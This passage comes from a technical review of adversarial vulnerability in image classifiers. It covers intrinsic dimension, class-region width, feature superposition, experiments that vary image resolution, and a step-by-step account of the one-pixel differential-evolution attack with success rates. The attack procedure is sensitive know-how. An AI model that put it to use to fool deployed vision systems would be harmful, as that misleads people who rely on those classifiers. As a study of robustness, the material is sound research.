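| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |

The methods disagree on which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension, but all the estimates are far below $n$.

Training does little to constrain how a network responds in the remaining directions. Suppose images have two pixels, where the first separates the classes and the second is always 0.5. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and 5 and a suitable constant term gives the same answers on these images as one with weights of 1 and 0. But it is much easier to fool, because changing the second pixel moves its score five times as far as changing the first by the same amount.

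Such useless weights can remain from the random start of training. Gradient descent changes a neuron's first-layer weights by combinations of training images, so it never alters them in a direction where all the images are zero. Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied data in a low-dimensional subspace and concluded that the trained networks are vulnerable to attacks perpendicular to it. Because the weights in those directions stay random, the gradient there keeps the $\sqrt{n}$ growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for untrained networks.

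Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability would vanish if training ran to convergence, because the learned weights keep growing until the leftovers are negligible. They propose another source. In their model, each observed image is

$$\tilde{x} = Mx + \zeta + \omega,$$

where $x$ holds the $d$ numbers that really matter, $M$ places them in the $n$-dimensional space without distorting distances, $\zeta$ is a small random shift shared by a cluster of similar images, and $\omega$ is noise. A fully trained two-layer ReLU network has first-layer weights that are weighted sums of the training images. The weights therefore include parts of $\zeta$ and $\omega$ that point off the data surface. On clean images, these parts act like constant terms and do no harm, but an attacker can push the image along them.

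For this model, Haldar and colleagues prove that the network classifies new images of the same kind correctly with high probability, while the perturbation needed to fool it shrinks as $n - d$ increases, approaching zero for L-infinity attacks. The proof assumes that the clusters have nearly perpendicular centres and that training has converged, conditions that may not hold in practice. They show a digit 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after faint changes to the background, where digits normally don't vary. Their experiments on simulated and real datasets also support their explanation over the leftover-weights one.

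Galloway and colleagues' result with weight decay on enlarged digits fits this idea, because the penalty shrinks weights that don't help classify the images. But *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) reports adversarial examples that lie on the data surface, so unconstrained directions can't explain every adversarial example.

### The region a network assigns to a class

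People recognise only a small fraction of all possible images as cats. A network may confidently label far more images "cat", including some that look like noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that this excess causes adversarial examples. If the images a network labels "cat" fill almost the whole input space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them.

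They define a class's region as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that level. They then measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Strictly speaking, the region has the full $n$ dimensions in any network whose output changes continuously, because a sufficiently small change in any direction stays inside it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the region extends in those directions.

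| Images or network | Participation ratio | $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, both across 18 CIFAR-10 networks and among ImageNet networks. In one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the samples for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140 or less and looked like those animals, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, had regions about as wide for gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

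These correlations don't show that narrowing the regions would make a network robust, because none of the networks was trained to have narrower regions. Part of the correlation may also come from the sampling method, which starts from random noise with a participation ratio close to $n$. When a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a short distance, so the samples still look more like that noise than they do for a robust network, where the search has to go further. A high ratio might therefore be a consequence of short distances to the region rather than their cause.

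To support the causal claim, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random point to a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance is about

$$\frac{n - d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right)^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. It falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. In L2 length, that is a drop from 22 to 7. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks give way to perturbations of about 0.13 to 0.17, so the calculation gets the direction right but leaves most of the effect unexplained.

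### Features that share directions inside a network

Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so some features must share directions. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) argues that superposition can cause adversarial examples, because changing one feature then affects others.

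Suppose, for example, that a network stores four classes in two internal dimensions, with class 1 pointing right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. Evidence for class 3 then cancels evidence for class 1. An input with evidence of 0.6 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2 belongs to class 1. If an attacker adds 0.15 of evidence for class 3, the score for class 1 falls to 0.45 and the network classifies the input as class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. With four internal dimensions, each class could have its own direction and this attack would fail.

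Stevinson and colleagues tested this with small linear networks whose task was to identify the class with the most evidence. The task was simple enough that they could recalculate the true class after every attack. They varied the number of classes, $k$, and the width, $m$, of a bottleneck that all the network's information had to pass through. Projected gradient descent found perturbations whose cosine similarity to those predicted from the shared directions was 0.97 with 6 classes and a width of 2, and 0.92 with 90 classes and a width of 30. A similarity of 1 means an identical direction. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when $m$ equalled $k$. Robust accuracy fell when they added classes and kept $m$ fixed.

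These are interventions, since the researchers controlled how many features had to share directions. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The researchers put a bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers, a kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained them on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. For each attack, they compared the effect on classes other than the original and the target with the effect predicted from the shared directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10 dimensions, one for each class.

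This experiment changes the bottleneck, but the correlation describes the pattern of the attacks, not how large they have to be. The attacks also still succeeded with a bottleneck of 10, which gives the last layer enough room for every class. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay also reduced the CIFAR-10 representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest weight decay may therefore increase vulnerability. Galloway and colleagues found the opposite on enlarged digits. The two findings are compatible, because weight decay could remove useless input weights while also crowding the network's internal features into fewer dimensions.

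### How defenders of a dimension effect can reply

The experiments on data and task keep $n$ fixed, so they can show that other properties matter but can't rule out an effect of $n$. In Ding and colleagues' averaging problem, robustness at a fixed L-infinity budget gets worse as $n$ grows. In preliminary tests, Kunhardt and colleagues found that enlarged colour-channel digits were slightly less robust than the originals. The difference was small compared with the gap between the digits and CIFAR-10, and size may not have caused it, because the networks for the two versions weren't identical.

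According to the theory of unconstrained directions, $n$ itself affects vulnerability. Haldar and colleagues say that needlessly high resolution makes networks more vulnerable because it adds dimensions without adding useful detail. By their estimates, $n - d$ is between 746 and 771 for MNIST and between 3,040 and 3,063 for CIFAR-10. These gaps are so close to $n$ that comparing the two datasets can't separate an effect of the gap from an effect of $n$.

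Salvatore and colleagues reject $n$ as the critical quantity because it is the same for fragile and robust networks on the same dataset. Their account explains why one CIFAR-10 network is more robust than another, but not why ordinary networks differ between datasets. The region of an ordinary network has a participation ratio close to $n$ on CIFAR-10 and at least 86% of $n$ on ImageNet, so among ordinary networks, the region has more dimensions when the images are larger.

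## What happens when only the resolution changes

MNIST and ImageNet differ in much more than size, so a cleaner test is to train separate networks on versions of the same pictures at several resolutions. If trained networks behave like untrained ones, the change needed per value should shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its L2 length should stay constant. The geometric bound for images spread evenly through the cube also gives a constant L2 length. But if the data matter more than the pixel count, enlarging a picture without adding detail should leave the change per value the same, and the L2 length should grow as $\sqrt{n}$.

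### Copying pixels adds dimensions but no information

Suppose every pixel of a picture becomes a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. The input dimension grows from $n$ to $b^2n$, but the picture contains no new information. Let $f$ be a classifier for the small pictures. A classifier for the large ones can average each block and pass the averages to $f$. On clean pictures, it gives the same answers as $f$.

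Now an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the large picture. The change that reaches $f$ at pixel $i$ is the block average

$$\bar\delta_i = \frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{j \in \text{block } i}\delta_j.$$

An average is never larger in size than its largest term, and its square is never larger than the average of the squares:

$$|\bar\delta_i| \le \max_{j \in \text{block } i}|\delta_j|, \qquad \bar\delta_i^2 \le \frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{j \in \text{block } i}\delta_j^2.$$

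Summing the second inequality over all blocks gives $\|\bar\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2/b$. To move the input of $f$ by a given L2 length, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation at least $b$ times as long. Differences within a block cancel out in the average, so the attacker does best by changing all the pixels in a block equally, which turns the inequalities into equalities.

The table applies this to the average distances that Carlini and Wagner measured for an ordinary MNIST network, with $b = 8$.

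| Quantity | 28 × 28 digit | Enlarged to 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity change needed | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MSE needed | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| L2 length needed | 1.36 | 10.9 |
| Effect on $f$'s input of turning one pixel from black to white | 1 | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 |

Adding pixels doesn't by itself force a classifier to become more vulnerable. When an image and its perturbation are enlarged by a factor of $b$ per side, the L-infinity change and the MSE stay the same, the L2 length grows by a factor of $b$, and a single altered pixel has only $1/b^2$ of its former effect.

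Shafahi and colleagues prove that no classifier for the enlarged pictures can withstand L2 perturbations more than $b$ times as long as the best small-picture classifier can. If one could, enlarging small pictures and feeding them to it would give a small-picture classifier more robust than the best possible one, which is a contradiction.

The argument is about the best possible classifier, which ordinary training may not find. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers did come close to it on enlarged digits. Three groups have tested deep networks.

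| Experiment | Pictures | How the size changed | Sides (pixels) | $n$ | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | MNIST | copying pixels | 28, 56, 112 | 784 to 12,544 | L2 length |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | copying pixels | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 3,072 to 196,608 | success at a fixed L-infinity budget |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | VegSeed, Food-30, ResynthDB | shrinking large pictures | 64, 128, 256, 400 | 12,288 to 480,000 | MSE for 90% success |

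### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than a network for the originals, even when perturbations were measured in L2. Fooling an averaging classifier would have required a perturbation twice as long in L2 each time the image's side doubled. They attribute the networks' weakness to the training process, since their theorem rules out a disadvantage in the enlarged data. Pan and Zufelt also found larger digits easier to attack, and suggest that a network overfits when it has more input values than such a simple task requires.

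The network design may have contributed. Shafahi and colleagues adapted only the fully connected layer to the new size, so each convolutional filter covered a smaller part of an enlarged digit.

After adversarial training, however, the curve of attack success against L2 length was twice as wide at 56 pixels as at 28, and its width doubled again at 112. The theorem predicts this doubling for the best possible classifiers. Each network also went abruptly from highly robust to highly vulnerable at a critical length. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspect that these networks were close to the theoretical limit.

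The limit on perturbation size during training could also have caused some of the doubling. The networks were trained on adversarial examples generated with Mądry and colleagues' method, which limits how much each pixel value can change. If that limit was the same at every image size, doubling the side also doubled the maximum L2 length of the training perturbations, and robust networks often withstand perturbations only slightly larger than those they were trained on.

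Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and nearly equal input dimensions (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were still much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Kunhardt and colleagues found the same at 32 by 32 pixels, so the gap between the two datasets can be large even without a difference in $n$.

### Enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures

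Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took more care to keep the network the same, giving every network eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. They spaced out the points that each filter samples in proportion to the image size, so that a filter covered a similar part of the scene at every resolution. They trained one network for each combination of image size and strength of adversarial training, and attacked each one with projected gradient descent. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a step in an 8-bit image.

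Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability increased with size. The L1 norm of the loss gradient, which determines the effect of a small L-infinity attack, grew roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, or eightfold as image width rose from 32 to 256 pixels. In an averaging classifier it wouldn't have grown, because each derivative would shrink by a factor of $b^2$ while the number of derivatives rose by the same factor. So the trained networks' outputs depended on differences between pixels in the same block, which carry no information about the class.

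Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth in vulnerability with image size and eventually eliminated it. Clean accuracy hardly changed at first, but it began to fall at about the training strength where the effect of size had nearly disappeared. For a given clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say it is as if the networks had first shrunk the images to their original size.

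The theories of unconstrained directions suggest two possible sources of the unwanted reactions. Exact copying creates no variation within a block, which rules out the small off-surface variations that Haldar and colleagues blame. Random weights left over from the start of training are a more likely cause, and Galloway and colleagues' weight-decay result on enlarged digits supports this explanation. Galloway and colleagues also suspected batch normalisation, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used after every convolution.

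On training pictures, gradient norms fell during training and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training. On test pictures, they rose during training and still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to the large gradients they had before training when they are away from the training pictures. But the loss gradient also approaches zero when a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1. Networks do this more often on pictures they have trained on, so the difference between training and test pictures may partly reflect confidence rather than distance from the decision boundary.

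On images enlarged to 256 pixels, networks with little or no adversarial training became more vulnerable to adversarial examples after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data), even though the test error kept falling throughout training. Stopping earlier gave a less accurate but more robust network.

Copied pixels are an artificial case, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with real detail. They merged similar ImageNet categories into 12 classes, with about 80,000 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability again depended on size in much the same way. This time, however, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the large pictures than on the shrunken ones. This suggests that larger inputs are not harmful in themselves, since shrinking the pictures did not help.

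### Shrunken photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments. Their pictures were originally between 512 by 512 and 3,456 by 4,608 pixels, and they shrank each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. They trained four kinds of network:

- MobileNetV3-Small and EfficientNetV2-Small, two compact convolutional networks
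- ResNet-50
- the image half of CLIP, with a small new classifier on top

They trained each in four ways: normally, adversarially, on JPEG-compressed pictures, and on pictures cleaned by an AI denoiser. With four resolutions and three datasets, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

Their attack followed the gradient for up to 5,000 steps, with no effective limit on the perturbation, and stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed. They tuned the step size to keep the perturbation small. For each network, they recorded the MSE needed for 90% success.

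This MSE fell as the images got larger. On Food-30, it fell at every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of network and training method. On ResynthDB, there were two small exceptions, both for MobileNet. From 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB.

When $n$ grows, the MSE can fall without the perturbation getting shorter, because the L2 length is $\sqrt{n \cdot \text{MSE}}$. For Food-30 at 64 pixels, this length is $\sqrt{12{,}288 \times 0.000316} \approx 2.0$. The table gives both measures for the most robust network in each case, with the MSE in units of 0.00001.

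| Side | $n$ | VegSeed MSE | VegSeed L2 | Food-30 MSE | Food-30 L2 | ResynthDB MSE | ResynthDB L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 66.7 | 2.9 | 31.6 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 1.2 |

As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the change needed per value fell on all three datasets, but the total length of the change rose. On VegSeed, a typical value had to change by 6.6 steps of an 8-bit image at 64 pixels and by 1.7 steps at 400.

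The measured L2 lengths grew by factors of 1.6 on VegSeed, 2.6 on Food-30 and 1.3 on ResynthDB, which lie between the two simple predictions. The number of values grew 39-fold, so if the L2 length had stayed constant, the MSE would have fallen 39-fold. A classifier that averaged the copied pixels would have kept the MSE constant and needed an L2 length 6.25 times as large.

Whether larger photographs are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue for comparing the change per value. Pixel values in natural images have similar statistics at every resolution, so the L2 length of the picture grows as $\sqrt{n}$. A constant change per value keeps the perturbation in proportion to the picture, and they think the eye is sensitive to that ratio. They acknowledge that the eye also responds differently to fine and coarse patterns. Measured by change per value,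 the larger photographs were easier to attack.

Some networks became easier to fool on both measures. The next table gives the L2 length for ordinary networks on two of the datasets.

| Ordinary network | Food-30, 64 pixels | Food-30, 400 pixels | ResynthDB, 64 pixels | ResynthDB, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
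| EfficientNet | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

On ResynthDB, across four training methods, seven of the eight versions of MobileNet and ResNet-50 needed shorter perturbations at 400 pixels than at 64, and the eighth needed about the same length. All eight versions of EfficientNet and CLIP needed longer perturbations at 400 pixels, as did all 16 networks on Food-30. Every network was tested on the same pictures at the same sizes, so neither the pictures nor their sizes can explain why the designs differed on ResynthDB.

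The smallest of these perturbations would be hard to use in practice. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change per value is about 0.06 of an 8-bit step, so saving the picture in an 8-bit file would round away most of the perturbation.

### What else changes when a photograph shrinks

Shrinking a photograph reduces $n$ but also removes fine detail. This probably affects ResynthDB most, because its classes are AI image generators, and the clues that distinguish them may be faint textures that are visible at 400 pixels but not at 64. A network that relies on faint clues is easy to fool, because an attacker only has to overwrite them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that the effect is stronger where classification depends on weak cues.

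The extra detail also made the networks for larger pictures more accurate in general, so they could make fewer total errors than the networks for small pictures when the attack budget was very small. This was possible even though an attacker could make them misclassify a picture they had gotten right with a smaller change per value.

Pretraining is another complication, because features learned at one scale may suit some of the four resolutions better than others. All the networks except CLIP had learned from ImageNet before training on the new pictures, and CLIP had learned from images and text from the web. A fixed-size filter also covers a much larger part of a scene at 64 pixels than at 400, a difference that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues removed by spacing out their filters.

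On ResynthDB, the most robust network changed with image size. It was MobileNet with adversarial training at the two smaller sizes, EfficientNet with adversarial training at 256 pixels, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. JPEG compression involves rounding, which can interfere with a gradient attack, so the true distance for CLIP may be shorter than the measured one. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust at every size.

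The adversarial training may have favoured small images. Its attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training perturbation could have an L2 length above 2.0 at any resolution. That limits the typical change per pixel value to 0.018 at 64 pixels and 0.0029 at 400. The training can't be the whole explanation, since the MSE also fell for networks without adversarial training.

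The CLIP models are the most informative case because they resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so the network always receives 150,528 values. Yet for the ordinary CLIP model, the MSE needed for an adversarial example fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB as the image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The network's input dimension can't have caused this because it stayed the same, while the detail in the photographs and the number of values the attacker controlled both changed.

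*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) compares attacks at two resolutions while keeping the network and the content of the picture the same. It tests detectors that score whether a picture comes from an unfamiliar dataset. The network needs inputs of 384 by 384 pixels, so the 32-by-32 CIFAR pictures must be enlarged first. The attacker changes either the small picture before enlargement, which has 3,072 values, or the enlarged one, which has 442,368. At a given perturbation size, the attack on the small picture was less effective, whether that size was measured in L2 or L-infinity.

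The L-infinity result is unsurprising, since an attacker with the large picture can reproduce nearly any enlarged version of a small perturbation. The same argument doesn't guarantee an advantage in L2, because enlarging a smooth perturbation twelvefold in each direction makes its L2 norm about 12 times as large. There, the attacker with the large picture must gain from patterns too fine for the small picture to hold, which a network that averaged blocks of pixels would ignore. The attack changed a detector's score, not a class label, but the experiment shows that control over more values can help an attacker even when the picture and the network stay the same.

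Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call high input dimension a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability, but they leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible. The copied-pixel experiments provide some evidence that the networks are. In those experiments, the best achievable robustness per value doesn't depend on image size, but ordinary networks still became more vulnerable as image size increased, and adversarial training or weight decay could remove the effect. The cause is less certain for photographs because the data change with the resolution.

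### Targeted attacks at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked the most robust networks with every class in turn as the target. They excluded images that belonged to the target class or that the network already assigned to it. Some targets required much larger perturbations than others, but attacks were feasible in practice for every pairing of original and target class. For every dataset, the MSE needed for targeted attacks also fell as image size increased.

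The table gives the MSE for 90% success in a targeted attack, divided by the MSE for an untargeted one. "Average" is the average over target classes, and "hardest" is the most difficult target class.

| Dataset and target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
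| Food-30, hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

The ratios of L2 lengths are the square roots of these numbers, so a targeted attack on an average class needed a perturbation about 1.5 to 2 times as long. On VegSeed and Food-30, the ratio was lower at 400 pixels than at 64. On ResynthDB, it fell and then rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations, but the change of network at 400 pixels could also have caused it.

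They also report that the difference between the two MSEs shrinks as resolution increases, which fits their theorem that the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen target class eventually becomes negligible. This is weak evidence, because the difference would fall 39-fold from 64 to 400 pixels per side even if both L2 lengths stayed the same.

The L2 lengths don't follow the theorem closely. If Food-30's 30 classes had equally large regions, the theorem would allow an extra length of about 1.0 for a targeted attack at any resolution. The measured extra length grew from 1.7 to 3.2. But the theorem requires bounded density, which these pictures lack.

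In Rony and colleagues' attacks, targeting the hardest class required a relatively larger perturbation on ImageNet than on MNIST. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a likelier reason than the size of its images. When images grew but the number of classes stayed fixed, the L2 multiplier for the hardest class fell from 2.5 to 1.8 on VegSeed and from 2.3 to 2.1 on Food-30, and on ResynthDB it was 2.5 at both the smallest and largest sizes.

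## Evolutionary search when only a few pixels may change

The attacks in the resolution experiments could change every value in a picture, but each only slightly. An attacker can instead change only a few pixels, each by as much as the pixel range allows. One pixel is 1/784 of an MNIST digit, 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 picture and about 1/50,000 of an ImageNet photograph. If the damage depends on the share of the picture that changes, changing a fixed number of pixels should do less damage to a larger image.

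### How differential evolution finds a pixel

The best-known attack of this kind changes a single pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) searches for that pixel with differential evolution, an evolutionary search that makes new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones. The attacker sees only the network's class probabilities.

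Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers and a five-pixel candidate has 25. The search has five steps:

1. Create 400 candidates. Their positions are random, and their colour values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, on a scale from 0 to 255.
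2. Apply each candidate to the picture, submit the result to the network and record a fitness score. In a targeted attack, the score is the probability of the target class.
3. For each of the 400 candidates, make one new candidate, the child, by combining three random members of the population.
4. Submit the 400 new pictures. A child replaces the candidate with the same number in the list if it has a better score, and otherwise the old candidate stays.
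5. Return to step 3, for at most 100 generations. A targeted attack stops early if the target class reaches a probability of 50%.

The standard rule for making a child is

$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\big(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\big),$$

where $g$ is the generation, $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$ are three different random members, and $F$ is a scale factor, here 0.5. Su and colleagues print a plus sign where the minus should be, although they call it the usual formula. A later extension of their attack, *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* (2023), has the minus sign.

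An example shows why the sign matters.

| Candidate | Horizontal | Vertical | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{r1}$ | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| $x_{r2}$ | 14 | 20 | 250 | 60 | 30 |
| $x_{r3}$ | 8 | 16 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Child, with the minus sign | 13 | 14 | 250 | 20 | 80 |
| Child, with the plus sign | 21 | 30 | 400 | 120 | 130 |

The plus sign is probably a misprint, because it would move most children far towards one corner of the picture and give them colours outside the valid range. With a minus sign, the child is a modest variation on $x_{r1}$.

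Using the differences between candidates makes the step size adjust automatically. At first the candidates are spread across the picture, so the differences are large and the children land far away. As the survivors gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink, and the search tries nearby positions and similar colours. Each child competes with only one older candidate, so a good candidate in one part of the picture doesn't immediately replace weaker ones elsewhere.

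A full run takes about 40,000 queries, or 39 for each pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. Random guessing also works fairly well. On three CIFAR-10 networks, random changes to random pixels succeeded on 50%, 42% and 16% of the pictures, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for differential evolution. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the method, because Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 tries per picture but also say that both methods used 80,000 queries. If 100 tries is correct, many pictures must have a lot of vulnerable pixels.

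A one-pixel perturbation is small only in L0. On the All Convolutional Network, one of the three CIFAR-10 networks, successful attacks changed each colour value of the pixel by an average of 123 out of 255, which gives an average L2 length of at least 0.84. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed a length of only 0.17 on their own CIFAR-10 network. One-pixel attacks show that the build-up of many small changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed as the reason networks are so sensitive, isn't the only way to fool a network. Su and colleagues suggest that this build-up might not be necessary to explain the sensitivity. But one-pixel attacks rely on one large change, so they are weak evidence about why perturbations with a small L2 or L-infinity size work.

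### From one pixel to five

In their main experiment, Su and colleagues attacked 500 images per network from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked.

| Pixels | Network | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Convolutional Network | 19.82% | 68.71% |
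| 1 | Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% |
| 1 | VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% |
| 3 | All Convolutional Network | 40.57% | 86.53% |
| 5 | unclear | 44.00% | 86.34% |

Changing three pixels instead of one doubled the targeted success rate on the All Convolutional Network. Changing five instead of three seems to have added little, and the untargeted rate appears to level off at 86%. However, according to the caption of the original table, the five-pixel results are for Network in Network, while the text describes both the three-pixel and five-pixel attacks as tests of the All Convolutional Network. If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks, and comparing them can't show whether the gain levels off.

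The 2023 extension gives a clearer comparison because it tests one, three and five pixels on every network. It uses the same population size and number of generations but changes $F$ during the search, gradually shifts from building on random candidates to building on the best one, and mixes each child with an older candidate. The table gives its untargeted success rates, with targeted rates in brackets.

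| Dataset | Network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 40% (17%) | 71% (40%) | 84% (52%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 44% (17%) | 75% (42%) | 83% (52%) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 52% (33%) | 77% (61%) | 84% (74%) |
| MNIST | ResNet | 4% (not reported) | 40% (10%) | 60% (28%) |
| MNIST | Network in Network | 4% (10%) | 26% (27%) | 51% (34%) |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 10% (9%) | 37% (23%) | 56% (31%) |

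On CIFAR-10, raising the limit from one pixel to three increases the untargeted success rate by about 25 to 31 percentage points, while raising it from three to five adds 7 to 13. The second gain is smaller partly because fewer images are left to attack. With three pixels, the attack succeeded on just over half of the images that had survived one pixel, and with five it succeeded on 30% to 45% of the remainder. On MNIST, where most digits survive a one-pixel attack, the gains do not consistently shrink.

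These rates are rough. The paper doesn't give the number of images attacked, but the untargeted rates are all whole percentages and nearly all the targeted rates are multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 100 images and 90 targeted attempts. For Network in Network on MNIST, the targeted rate is 10% and the untargeted rate is 4%. The targeted rate couldn't be higher on the same digits if the search found every solution, so either the digits differed or the untargeted search missed some solutions.

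An older local search, which Su and colleagues cite for comparison, exceeded their 86% success rate. It changed about 30 pixels, or 3% of the picture, and fooled two networks of the same designs on 98% of pictures.

### Why extra pixels can't remove a solution, but a search can miss it

An attacker who may change up to five pixels can still change only one, so any picture that can be attacked with one pixel can also be attacked with five. The share of pictures with an adversarial example therefore never falls as the pixel limit rises, but the number of possible sets of pixel positions grows enormously.

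| Pixels changed | MNIST, 28 × 28 | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 227 × 227 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 1,024 | 51,529 |
| 3 | 80 million | 178 million | 23 trillion |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 3 billion trillion |

With 40,000 queries, a five-pixel search on CIFAR-10 can make only one query for every 230 million sets of positions. It also cannot easily leave a pixel unchanged, since a random colour almost never matches the original. To rediscover a one-pixel solution, it has to find the right pixel without the other four changes undoing its effect.

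But the difficulty of a search depends more on the share of candidates that work than on the number of candidates, and extra pixels can increase that share. Suppose that 1% of all choices of a pixel and a colour fool the network, and that changing other pixels doesn't undo the effect. A random five-pixel candidate has five chances to include a working pixel, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. Some combinations will also work even though none of their pixels would work alone. The rise in success from one to five pixels suggests that these benefits usually outweigh the difficulty of searching a larger space.

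An ImageNet picture has 50 times as many pixel positions as a CIFAR-10 picture, but if the same fraction of positions were vulnerable in both, a random guess would be just as likely to hit a vulnerable one.

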